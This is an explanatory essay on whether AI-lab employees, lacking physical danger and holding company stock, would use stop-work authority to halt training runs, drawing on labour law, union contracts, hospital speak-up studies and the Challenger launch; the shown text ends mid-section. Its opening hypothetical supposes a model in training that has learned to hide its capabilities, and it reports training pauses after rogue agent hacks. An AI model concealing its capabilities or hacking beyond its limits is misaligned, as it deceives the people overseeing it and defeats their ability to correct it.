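# How the Lack of Physical Danger and the Holding of Company Stock Affect AI Employees' Willingness to Halt Work

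## What stop-work rights and employee shares are

In oil, chemicals and construction, many employers let any worker stop a job that looks unsafe. Some people who worry about advanced AI want the companies building it to give their staff the same power. It is less clear whether staff would use it, as the examples of two imagined workers show.

One worker is a rigger, who attaches loads to a crane on a building site. She sees the sling begin to slip on a steel beam hanging above her and signals the crane operator to stop. The US crane rule, as published by FindLaw, requires anyone who notices a safety problem to give a stop signal and the operator to obey it. The lift pauses while someone secures the beam again. By stopping the lift, she avoids being hit by the beam and loses little or no pay.

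The other is a researcher at a company that trains AI models. He thinks, based on test results, that a model still in training has learned to hide what it can do, and he wants to stop the training run until colleagues have investigated. He is in no physical danger. If he is right and the run continues, the harm will probably reach other people first, perhaps months later. He also holds stock in the company, which a long stop might make less valuable. He may be just as conscientious as the rigger, but how much harder is it for him to stop the work, and how much of that difficulty comes from the lack of danger rather than from the stock?

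### Stop-work authority and the right to refuse

Stop-work authority is an employer's policy that any worker may stop a job they think is unsafe, whether the danger is to themselves or others. According to Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, a magazine guide for employers, the employer may not then simply bring in another worker who is willing to continue. It has to look for the root of the hazard and keep the worker who spoke up informed of what it finds and changes. A worker can stop just because they feel uneasy at a height or in a confined space, and if the employer then concludes that the site is safe, it can move them to other work.

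The right to refuse legally protects a worker who declines a dangerous task, usually one that endangers that worker. In the United States, it applies only when the task would expose the person refusing it to a grave and urgent danger, according to *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, a page from OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator. A worker whose employer retaliates can complain to OSHA within 30 days.

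Suppose a rigger walks past a trench and thinks its walls are about to give way. If her supervisor tells her to climb in, she may have a legal right to refuse. But if she is standing safely at the edge while a different crew digs, she would be stopping other people's work rather than refusing a dangerous task of her own, and according to Safety+Health, US law does not protect her to the same degree. She has to rely on her employer to have a stop-work policy and follow it.

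The law sometimes requires a stop-work policy. US federal rules for offshore oil and gas, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), require operators to give all personnel the authority to stop work, without fear of reprisal, when they see an imminent danger. This includes danger of significant harm to land, air or sea, as well as death or serious injury. Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately. Work resumes once the person with final authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and the operator must put that decision in writing. A platform worker who is in no danger can therefore stop a job to keep oil off the coast. That worker's position is much closer to the AI researcher's than the rigger's is.

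### What a halt would stop at an AI developer

A halt is a stop to training, internal use or release that an AI developer or its staff make for safety reasons and that lasts until a review. AI developers here are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, on the latest models that the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also paused internal runs in which its models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then allowed that work to resume piece by piece. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped some training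 of unreleased models for several weeks. A halt can also delay a release, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. In all these cases other work continued, and the companies announced the halts as their own decisions.

Stop-work authority would let a single employee halt work. Writers on forums about AI risk have floated the idea. One exchange began with the hope that everyone with power at an AI developer, including the engineers who do much of the hard thinking, would treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. A commenter responded that stop-work authority lets staff at any level stop unsafe work in other industries, and wondered whether something similar in spirit was feasible at the top AI labs. A reply called this a dream, though still several steps away.

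### How employees come to own part of the company

An engineer with that power would often own part of the company as well. An employee may hold this ownership, called equity, as shares, options or rights to future shares. A share is a unit of ownership, and its price depends largely on what buyers expect the company to earn. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in equity so that employees gain when the company does.

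An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. NCEO's *Stock Options, Restricted Stock, Phantom Stock, Stock Appreciation Rights (SARs)* explains that companies usually set this price at the share's market value on the day they grant the option. If the market price later rises, the employee can exercise the option, buying the share for less than it is now worth. The difference between the market price and the exercise price is called the spread. If the market price never rises above the exercise price, the employee has no reason to buy and the option expires worthless. Option holders are not shareholders and cannot vote until they exercise, as Holloway's *Stock Options* notes.

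Restricted stock is shares that a company grants as pay but that the employee cannot sell, and may have to forfeit, until certain conditions are met. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver shares once the conditions are met. If the employee paid nothing for them, these shares have value at any price above zero, whereas an option is worth exercising only when the share price is above the exercise price.

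Vesting is the schedule by which equity becomes the employee's to keep. Employees usually have to stay in the job for their equity to vest, often for three to five years for restricted stock. Someone who leaves halfway through the schedule forfeits any equity that has not yet vested.

Even vested equity may be hard to sell. A private company's shares do not trade on an exchange, and many private companies restrict sales until they go public or another firm buys them. Some hold a tender offer in the meantime, which is an organised sale in which employees sell shares to investors or back to the company. Morgan Stanley's *Helping Employees Navigate Some Financial Implications of a Tender Offer* describes the usual form, in which the company sets the price in advance and decides who is eligible, and employees then typically have 20 business days to choose how much to sell. According to Carlton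 Fields' *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program*, a law firm's guide, private companies increasingly hold these sales on a recurring basis.

Even after a company goes public, a lock-up agreement can bar insiders, including employees, from selling their shares for a set time. The most common term is 180 days, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. Some lock-ups end in stages. Anthropic's shares began trading on 18 November 2026, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that current and former staff could sell some of theirs that same day. More shares are released on four dates between mid-December and early February, and then after each earnings report until, over about a year, none remain under lock-up. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 two days later, and holders could not sell their locked-up shares as the price fell.

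An employee's exposure is the part of their wealth that rises and falls with the employer's share price. It includes unvested equity and equity they cannot yet sell.

### One grant, from award to sale

Suppose the researcher joined when his company was private and its shares were worth $10. The company gave him 4,000 options with an exercise price of $10, and 1,000 restricted shares at no cost. A quarter of each vests at the end of every year for four years. (These figures are invented and leave out tax. Real holdings at AI developers can be far larger.)

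On the day of the award, the options have no spread and he owns none of the restricted shares outright. Two years later, the share price has reached $30 and half of the grant has vested. The company holds a tender offer at that price and lets staff sell up to half of their vested equity. He exercises 1,000 options for $10,000, sells those shares for $30,000, and keeps the $20,000 difference. He also sells 250 of his vested restricted shares for $7,500. He now has $27,500 in cash, which a later fall in the share price would not reduce.

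He still has 3,000 options and 750 shares, some vested and some not, when he sees the worrying test results.

| Share price | Spread on 3,000 options | Value of 750 shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| $20 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| $30 (today) | $60,000 | $22,500 | $82,500 |
| $45 | $105,000 | $33,750 | $138,750 |

Above $10, every dollar on or off the share price moves his total by $3,750. A fall from $30 to $20 takes a third off the value of his shares but half off the spread on his options. Below $10 he would simply not exercise, so the options can do him no further harm, while the shares go on losing value. There is no ceiling in the other direction. (The table slightly understates the options, since one with years left to run has some value beyond today's spread.)

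If he halts the run, he could lose money in two ways. The halt might push the share price down, reducing the value of everything he has not sold. He might also lose his job, and would then forfeit the 2,000 options and 500 shares that have yet to vest, worth $55,000 at today's price, even if that price never moved.

A lower price hurts him only if it lasts until he can sell, or if he has to sell while it is low. If a two-week halt lowers the price to $20 but the price fully recovers by the next tender offer, he would have some anxiety but lose no money. A halt could also leave the price higher than it would otherwise have been, if it prevents an accident that would have frightened customers away. But he has to judge this in advance, and he may well expect investors to notice the delay rather than the accident it prevented.

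Suppose he keeps quiet and stays. After four years the whole grant has vested and the company lists its shares at $45, giving him $138,750 on paper. A lock-up prevents him from selling for 180 days. When it ends, the price is $35, and he sells everything for $101,250 after paying the exercise price. He could never have spent the other $37,500, though it probably felt like his. Those six months are also an awkward time to call a halt, because he can see the price every day but cannot sell.

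### The missing danger and the stock

The rigger has a self-protection motive for stopping work, the wish to avoid her own injury or death, because the beam could kill her. The researcher lacks this motive. He may believe that advanced AI endangers everyone, including him, but he shares that danger with the whole world and it is unlikely to arrive that day. He has to act on something else, such as duty or concern for strangers, which may or may not be enough. Lacking the self-protection motive does not give him a reason to want the run to continue.

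Owning stock gives an AI researcher a financial reason not to halt work. A rigger who owned shares in her building firm would have the same reason, but she would presumably still stop a lift if a beam were hanging over her. A researcher paid only a salary would still be in no physical danger. So if a developer bought back all its employees' shares, they would no longer stand to lose that money from a halt, but they still wouldn't have the rigger's reason to call one, which is her own safety.

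## How far industrial stop-work rights rest on workers protecting themselves

A rigger with the authority to stop a lift also has a personal reason to use it, because the beam could fall on her. If industrial workers mostly stop jobs to protect themselves, giving the same authority to AI employees, who are in no physical danger, might change very little. The law on refusing dangerous work largely supports that worry, but what crews do on site supports it much less.

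### Whose danger counts in law

Most laws on the right to refuse protect only workers who are themselves at risk. For example, Article 13 of Convention 155, a 1981 treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), requires countries that ratify it to protect a worker who leaves a situation he reasonably believes is an imminent and serious danger to his own life or health. Section 84 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which every state except Victoria has adopted, lets a worker stop if carrying on would expose him to a serious and immediate risk.

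The US rule, 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2), is stricter. According to a memo from the U.S. Department of Labor (2016), an employee may refuse work that exposes him to serious injury or death only if he acts in good faith, he has no reasonable alternative, and a reasonable person in his place would also see a real danger. OSHA adds that there must be too little time for an inspection, and that the employee should first have told his employer about the danger if he could. Under the regulation, workers have no general right to walk off a job because it might be unsafe.

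The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). At Whirlpool's household appliance plant in Marion, Ohio, a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught anything that fell from the overhead parts conveyors, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. Maintenance workers spent several hours a week clearing the screen, and one of them had recently fallen through it to his death. When a foreman told two others to do their usual work on it, they refused, and the company made them clock out. They lost about six hours' pay, according to the CWA union's guide *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*.

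The statute behind the rule does not mention a right to refuse work, but the Court reasoned that Congress had meant to prevent injuries, so the Secretary of Labor could find an implied right in it. The decision was unanimous, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981), but it let employers withhold pay for the time workers refuse to work. CWA also warns that an employer may discipline or fire a worker if a court later finds the refusal unreasonable or in bad faith.

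Under Section 502 of the US National Labor Relations Act, employees are not legally on strike if they stop work in good faith because conditions at their workplace are abnormally dangerous, so they do not break a union contract that bans strikes. They do not each have to be in danger, but the danger must be part of the conditions where they work.

In one British case, the right to refuse depended on how close the worker was to the danger. Hilgert (2013), in *Hazard or Hardship*, a history of the right to refuse, describes how ABC News fired Richard Gizbert, a London-based correspondent, after he turned down a third assignment to a war zone shortly before the Iraq War. A tribunal found the dismissal unfair and awarded him £98,781. ABC's appeal reduced the award to £60,000 and led to a ruling that he had not exercised a right to refuse, because his place of work was London and he was in no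 danger, having chosen not to go to the war. By that reasoning, he would have had to go to the war before he could refuse the assignment on safety grounds.

Other laws also cover danger to other people. The Canada Labour Code, which covers federally regulated industries such as railways and banks, lets an employee refuse to operate a machine or carry out an activity that endangers a co-worker. Quebec's workplace safety law extends to work that would endanger any other person. In Britain, section 100 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects an employee who takes appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger he reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), the case of a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, an appeal tribunal held that these other persons could be members of the public.

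US trucking law, at 49 USC 31105, protects a driver who refuses to drive because he reasonably fears that the vehicle's condition could seriously injure him or the public, provided he has asked his employer to fix it. Including the public makes sense because a truck with failing brakes can kill people in other vehicles. A similar Energy Department rule protects contractors' employees who refuse work out of a reasonable fear of serious injury to themselves, other employees or the public. Under the Code of Federal Regulations section *What constitutes "a reasonable fear of serious injury"?*, the fear can count as reasonable if a reasonable person in the same position would see a substantial risk of a serious accident or injury.

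Would any of these laws protect the AI researcher, who is worried about people outside his company?

| Law | Whose danger counts | The researcher's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention 155, Article 13 | The worker's own | He is in no immediate danger |
| US rule upheld in *Whirlpool* | The worker's own | The same |
| Australia's model Act, section 84 | The worker's own | The same |
| US National Labor Relations Act, section 502 | People working in abnormally dangerous conditions | His office is safe |
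| Canada Labour Code | The worker's own and co-workers' | The harm would mostly reach outsiders |
| Quebec's workplace safety law | The worker's own and any other person's | He would need to work in Quebec and show that his task endangers someone |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act, section 100 | The worker's own and other persons' | The danger has to seem serious and imminent |
| US trucking law | The driver's own and the public's | He does not drive a truck |
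| US Energy Department contractor rule | The worker's own, other employees' and the public's | He does not work for one of the department's contractors |

An AI researcher's best chance might be in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. He could argue that he was protecting the public, as the chef was. But the chef's customers would have eaten the chicken that day, whereas a model that is still in training might not harm anyone for months, if it ever does. So even a law that covers danger to the public might not protect him, because the harm is too far off. A right to refuse would also only let him stop his own work, and his colleagues could continue the training run.

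### What unions have bargained for

Employers are free to write stop-work authority policies that cover danger to anyone. The United Steelworkers, a union that represents many US refinery and steel workers, argues in *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) that a policy from management is not enough, because workers may not know about it or believe they can really use it. A union contract turns the policy into a right with a set procedure, and the union can step in when managers do not support it.

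One such contract, at Delaware City Refining, lets an employee stop a job because of a risk to themselves, other employees, the environment or the plant. Everyone affected by the stop keeps their full pay, even if there turns out to be no hazard. If the employee and the supervisor cannot agree, the dispute goes to the department manager and the president of the local union, who report to the refinery manager. In the steel industry, a contract with Cleveland-Cliffs sends disputes straight to an arbitrator, and the worker stays off the job in the meantime. At Chevron Phillips Chemical, work resumes only once the affected staff agree.

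United Steelworkers also wants workers to stop jobs as a group where they can, since management is much less likely to retaliate against many people than against one. This argument does not depend on who is in danger, so it would apply equally to a team of AI researchers.

Since 2017, California law has let any oil refinery worker, including a contractor's employee, recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge of a unit. That operator can shut the unit down without asking management. Neither person has to be near the hazard, and the employer must keep a record of every recommendation.

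The union is arguing for its own role, and it gives no figures on how often workers use these rights to protect someone else. But its contracts show that some employers will agree to stop-work authority that applies even when the worker is not in danger.

### What workers describe and what crews do

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry for *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018). They found that stopping an unsafe task depends on the circumstances as well as the worker's willingness. Workers worried about how other people would react, whether colleagues would agree about the risk and whether they would seem credible. Their experience and job security also mattered. Support from managers and their own team helped, as did a written policy, which workers could give as their reason for stopping.

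An AI researcher who wanted to halt a training run might have all of these worries. Physical danger does not remove them, though it may give a worker a stronger reason to act despite them. The study relies, however, on what people said about stopping work. Co-author David Provan acknowledged in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, that the team never observed anyone making the decision.

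Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) observed stop-work decisions in the field for *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* Havinga spent three months at a water utility and accompanied six repair crews, ten operators in all, as they fixed burst mains and leaking pipes. He took notes on what they did, asked them about it between jobs, and interviewed supervisors and safety staff. His team counted a stop whenever a crew considered not finishing a job at the assigned time with its usual members, or decided not to.

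By that definition, crews stopped often. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half the jobs Havinga saw. At least one job stopped on more than half of the days he observed. Crews usually just returned the job to the scheduling office with a note on what the next crew would need. New operators saw learning when to return a job as part of learning the work.

Operators' reasons for stopping were mostly practical. A job might be easier with other equipment or a bigger crew, or it might take longer than the time left in the shift. Sometimes a repair would have cut off water to many customers around dinner time. One job was inside a rail corridor, and nobody had arranged the railway observer that the rules required. Operators also talked about stopping because they were tired, or to avoid waking people with noisy work at night.

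This was dangerous work, close to traffic and heavy machinery, with water under pressure and sometimes asbestos in the pipes. Yet the operators did not think of most of these stops as safety decisions. Their own safety may still have been part of the reason, since a job that is easier with the right tool is often safer too. One operator said that stopping when you don't feel safe was "actually how we do things". But crews also stopped jobs when they weren't frightened, because someone could do the work better later.

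It also helped that operators could hand back a job without having to convince anyone, and that they knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue without getting into trouble. In the gas industry focus groups, by contrast, having to justify a stop was one of the things that discouraged people from stopping.

Crews were less willing to stop if customers had no water, if they had already dug a hole that the public could fall into, or if no other crew was free. They also knew that someone else would have to deal with any job they gave up. This was clearest at the most remote depot, where crews often heard what had happened to those jobs.

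Safety checklists led to only one of the stops, on the rail corridor job, and even there the operator already knew the rule and did not open the checklist. Almost every crew said some checklist items were impossible, but they carried on because the next crew would have had the same problem. An AI researcher may feel much the same about a halt if he expects another company to train a similar model anyway.

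The comparison with an AI halt is limited because Havinga and colleagues defined stopping work so broadly. When a repair crew hands over a leaking pipe, another crew fixes it, perhaps the next day. If a researcher halts a training run, there may be no better-equipped team to finish it, and the whole company will notice. On the podcast, Provan compared the crews' decisions with those of a pilot who refuses to take off with 300 passengers on board, or an operator who shuts down a nuclear power station. Havinga agreed that there are probably many difficult stops like these, but thought companies could avoid a lot of them by organising work differently. A halt at an AI developer would usually be one of the difficult ones.

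### Workers who stayed in danger, and workers who stopped for others

Workers in mortal danger often do not use their authority to stop work, so the motive to protect themselves is not enough. The United Steelworkers union collected findings on fatal accidents at sites with stop-work policies from the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents.

At the Tosco refinery in California in 1999, workers were replacing a pipe on a tower while the unit was still running. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, spilled onto hot equipment and caught fire, killing four of the five people on the tower. Managers said afterwards that the workers had the authority to stop and should have used it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board responded that such authority relies on individual workers being assertive, sometimes against a supervisor's direct instructions, while idle contractors and equipment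 cost the company money.

Eleven people died in 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Any employee could have stopped the work, but the Board found that workers are less likely to do so when they do not clearly understand the risk. The workers were in mortal danger, but this did not help them see that a barrier deep in the well had failed.

A fire at a Colorado hydroelectric plant in 2007 killed five members of a painting crew inside a tunnel. The power company's staff could order the crew to stop work, but the contract did not give the painters the same authority, even though they had the strongest motive to use it.

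(These are all cases in which stopping failed. Nobody investigates an explosion that a worker prevented, so they cannot tell us how often workers in danger do stop.)

Some workers see the danger and want to stop but risk losing their jobs if they do. Miners at a Chinese-owned copper mine in Zambia told Human Rights Watch that managers threatened to dismiss them if they refused to work in unsafe areas, as Hilgert recounts. He also describes Duane Carlson, a cement truck driver in Minnesota. After a mechanic and the company's own safety director confirmed problems with his truck, Carlson refused to drive it until someone repaired it. The owner swore at him and threatened to lay him off. The company did not call him back after a seasonal layoff, and he lost his case after five years in the courts.

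Workers also stop jobs to protect each other. For a master's thesis, *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six people with experience of safety-critical industries in Western Canada. They described formal schemes that paperwork and the risk of a reprimand had made counterproductive. In practice, unsafe work stopped when someone had a quick word with a colleague who was standing in the wrong place. Six interviews are a small sample, but such warnings are so ordinary that official records of stops probably miss most of them.

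Workers' motives can also be mixed. *Sounding off to stop the hurt*, an article in the safety magazine ISHN, describes an oilfield worker who refused to continue until the job was completely safe. His refusal protected his crew as well as himself, and a local safety network gave him its top prize of $1,000. It is hard to say how much of his decision was self-protection.

Concern for other people can also lead workers to keep going. Provan said on The Safety of Work that utility crews sometimes risk their own health and safety to keep a service running, and Havinga had seen the same at other utilities. An AI researcher who believes that a model will help cure diseases could want to continue for a similar reason.

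### What being in danger gives a worker

Being in danger can help a worker notice the hazard, want to act on it, get others to believe them, and qualify for legal protection. An AI employee is not in physical danger but may still have some of these advantages.

Workers tend to notice hazards in their own tasks. ISHN's *The stop work authority approach* points out that someone watching an unfamiliar job may not realise it is unsafe. But workers notice hazards as much because they know the work as because they are at risk. The Deepwater Horizon crew were at great risk and did not understand the danger. A researcher who reads a model's test results every day may be among the first to notice that something is wrong, even though it cannot hurt him.

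The lack of physical danger probably affects AI employees most by weakening their motivation to stop work. The two Whirlpool workers gave up six hours' pay rather than go out on a screen that had killed a colleague, and they probably would not have done so over a mild worry about somebody else's factory. The water crews needed much less motivation, but they also lost very little by stopping.

Danger can also make a worker more credible. If someone who usually climbs onto the screen refuses to go up today, colleagues can see that the fear is real. The researcher has only his test results and his judgement, which others may interpret differently. But if halting the run could cost him a lot of money, they would have some reason to think he was sincere. Even being believed may not be enough, as Carlson found after the company's own safety director had agreed with him.

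Legal protection depends most on workers protecting themselves. In most of the countries above, the law gives workers a right to refuse almost only when they are at risk themselves, with exceptions such as the provisions for British employees and American truck drivers. Stop-work authority depends little on risk to the worker, because contracts like the one at Delaware City also cover danger to other people and to the environment.

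Industrial stop-work rights therefore get most of their legal force from self-protection, but self-protection accounts for a smaller part of what workers actually do. How much smaller is uncertain, because neither the focus groups nor the study of the water crews measured how often people stop for their own safety and how often for someone else's. Self-protection probably matters most when stopping is expensive and a supervisor wants the work to continue, and a halt at an AI developer would usually meet both conditions. Even then, self-protection often fails to make workers stop, so the lack of physical danger puts the researcher at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than the comparison with the rigger suggests.

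## What motivates a halt when the danger falls mainly on other people

Many people who build AI believe it could one day kill everyone, including themselves, so even a researcher who is safe at his desk has something to fear. Why might that fear do so little to make him stop work, and what else could make him stop?

### A danger the researcher shares with everyone

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was supporting a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees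 were generally more concerned. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, warned that "most people could die" as he joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

Hubinger thought the risk from existing models was low and worried more about rapid progress and AI that improves itself, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, suspected that some of these posts were marketing by companies about to list their shares. Axios talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened. None of these sources surveyed the staff as a whole, so it is unclear how many would give an estimate like Hubinger's.

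Suppose our researcher agrees with Hubinger. A 10% chance of dying within ten years is alarming for a healthy person in his thirties, but spread evenly over the decade, it comes to roughly one in 35,000 on any given day. Today's risk is probably even lower, since Hubinger thinks most of the danger is still to come, whereas the rigger can see an immediate danger when the sling slips.

She can also remove almost all of her danger by stopping the lift. The researcher would stop one run at one company, perhaps for a few weeks, while the danger he fears comes from a whole industry over many years. He might think a halt would make him less safe if a less careful company took the lead. Axios describes the companies as facing the same dilemma, in which they either slow down and fall behind or press ahead and lose control.

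The researcher also faces what economists call the free-rider problem. If a colleague halts the run, the researcher is exactly as safe as if he had halted it himself, but the colleague has to argue with management and face any consequences. So the researcher has a reason to wait and see if someone else will do it. Everyone else who has seen the test results has the same reason, and the run may continue even if all of them want it to stop. The researcher cares just as much about his own death when others share the danger, but he can wait for one of them to act, unlike a rigger with a beam over her head, who has no time to wait.

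This argument is weaker if very few people have seen the results, because an employee then has hardly anyone else to wait for. It also applies mainly to self-interest. Suppose a halt would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If the employee cares only about his own survival, that barely justifies an awkward meeting. But with about eight billion people alive, the halt would save 8,000 of them on average. Someone who cares even slightly about strangers could therefore have a much stronger reason to halt than someone who cares only about himself.

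The best evidence on whether people act on reasons like that comes from jobs in which the person who could stop the work is safe but someone else is in danger.

### Speaking up for patients

A nurse who notices that a doctor has ordered the wrong dose is in no danger from it, but the patient may be. In *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (2014), Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen reviewed 26 studies of such situations. Staff spoke up only if they perceived a risk to the patient or the hospital. They were more likely to do so if the situation was clear, if they felt responsible for patients, or if they identified strongly with their profession.

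Staff kept quiet because they feared reprisals, conflict within the team and looking incompetent, and some expected that nobody would act on their concerns. Nurses in one study saw speaking up as high-risk and low-benefit. Even so, speaking up was not rare. In another study, about three quarters of the doctors could recall a trainee speaking up to prevent harm to a patient.

The free-rider problem may occur in hospitals too. One study in the review suggested that staff who look out for each other's errors can become less careful themselves, because they rely on colleagues to catch their mistakes. That study included only a few people from each specialty, and Okuyama and colleagues thought the idea needed more research.

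People's willingness to speak up can vary even when they rate the danger about the same. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, Schwappach and Gehring (2014) asked 1,013 people working in Swiss cancer care, mostly nurses and doctors, to imagine a colleague making each of four kinds of error. On average, they rated the potential harm to the patient almost the same in all four cases, at about 5.7 out of 7. Yet 90% said they would probably speak up about a nurse who broke a safety rule while preparing medication, and only 68% about a colleague who forgot to disinfect their hands. They were least willing when the person with unwashed hands was a senior doctor.

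Respondents also expected to feel more uncomfortable raising the missed disinfection than any other error, so embarrassment probably explains much of the gap. But danger also mattered, since they were more willing to speak up about an unchecked prescription if the drug was vincristine, a high-risk chemotherapy drug. They were less willing to raise that error if several other staff were present. Staff with managerial duties were more willing to speak up overall and less uncomfortable, although they rated the harm no higher than other staff did.

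These are people's predictions about themselves on a questionnaire, and they may well be optimistic. Other surveys asked staff what keeps them from speaking up. In *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, the most common answer was that it would be ineffective (38%). Among 314 hospital staff in South Korea, the most common answer was fear of a negative reaction (41%), according to *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version* of a questionnaire on the subject. Neither obstacle has much to do with how much staff care about patients.

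### Stopping the line at Virginia Mason

In 2002 executives from Virginia Mason, a medical centre in Seattle, visited a Toyota factory in Japan and saw that any worker could stop the assembly line to fix a defect. A survey that year had found that most of the hospital's staff expected to be punished, or even dismissed, if they reported their own mistakes. That autumn the hospital introduced Patient Safety Alerts, which any employee could call and an executive would respond to in person. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, a chapter on the programme, describes some managers' fear that mistakes were so common that the hospital would stop and never restart.

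At first, staff were reluctant to call alerts. Nurses were afraid of angry doctors, and doctors didn't want to go against other doctors. Some staff said they had reported problems before and nothing had happened, or that colleagues would shun them. Sarah Patterson, one of the hospital's leaders, thought there was a deeper reason as well. She said doctors and nurses have to play down their patients' risks in their own minds to get through the day. An AI researcher who believes his work might kill everyone could easily do the same.

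A nurse who was about to start a patient's chemotherapy noticed that two tests required by the protocol were missing. The doctor told her to go ahead anyway. She called the chief of cancer services, who told the doctor that the nurse was right. When the doctor phoned the nurse and verbally abused her, she called the chief again, and he had the doctor taken off duty during an investigation. Executives thanked her personally, and the story spread through the hospital.

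In November 2004, a technician preparing for a procedure on Mary McClinton, a 69-year-old patient, filled a syringe with antiseptic instead of contrast dye. Both liquids were clear and stood in identical unlabelled bowls. A doctor injected the antiseptic, and McClinton died 19 days later. People who had been in that room before had wondered whether the bowls were safe but hadn't said so. They had a passing doubt about somebody else's work and let it go, though they weren't callous and apparently nobody had threatened them. It seems easy to do the same with a puzzling test result.

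Staff had called more than 15,000 alerts by about 2010, an average of perhaps 160 a month. They called the 50,000th in September 2014, and by the end of that year the average had risen to 879 a month, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. The hospital had about 5,000 employees.

Part of this growth came from a change in the rules. At first only serious events counted, and staff and executives wasted time arguing about what was serious. From February 2005, anything that affected a patient's safety or wellbeing counted, even an out-of-date tuna sandwich. Only about 1% of alerts were "red", the category for life-threatening and other very serious events, and most of the others were closer to fault reports than to halts. If the share of red alerts was still 1% in 2014, staff were calling about nine a month.

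Fast repairs seem to have persuaded people to take part. Cathie Furman, the executive in charge of quality, said participation rose sharply once staff saw problems that had annoyed them for years get fixed. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, a study of operating room nurses in China, similarly found that nurses who thought well of the reporting system had more than twice the odds of having used it. But nurses who report problems also get to see the system work, so it is hard to tell whether the good opinion or the reporting came first.

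Virginia Mason also made speaking up a duty. Steve Spear, a lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) that this is a key part of the system because it goes further than giving staff a right to report and a promise that they won't get into trouble. The hospital's own institute, which has an interest in the programme's success, reports that 80% of answers to the hospital's 2013 survey agreed that staff speak up freely about risks to patients. Even by its account, a fifth of the answers did not agree after more than ten years of effort.

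### The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The engineers were safe in Utah, but seven people would be on board the shuttle in Florida, where freezing weather was forecast. Cold stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that hot gas would escape. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the seals could fail and people could die.

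According to the 1986 report of the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, Thiokol first recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F, the lowest at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers objected strongly on a conference call. One said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. In effect, Thiokol could have halted the launch just by keeping to its recommendation.

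Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk in private. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again and stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then approved the launch without the engineers' agreement. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, refused to sign the approval, so an executive in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing everyone on board.

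The engineers had reason to object, since they knew that people could die and they were responsible for the seals. They spoke up in front of their bosses and their biggest customer. But their data on cold seals were patchy, and Boisjoly later testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had originally advised against it.

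The AI researcher could find himself in the same position as the Thiokol engineers, who cared a great deal about the public but lost the argument to people entitled to overrule them. His test results would probably be open to more than one reading, and the people above him would have reasons to prefer the reassuring one. If so, caring more about the public would not help him much.

### An experiment with the motives separated

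People in a hospital or a rocket company act from several motives at once. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) separated some of these motives through a laboratory experiment with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

Some participants formed "firms" of one manager and two employees, and six others in each session played the public. The members of a firm first did puzzles and sums together for shared earnings, which gave them some loyalty to each other. The manager could then "break the law", which doubled a fund that the firm would share but took $1 from each member of the public. Each employee had to say in advance whether they would report a manager who did so. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and the public got nothing back.

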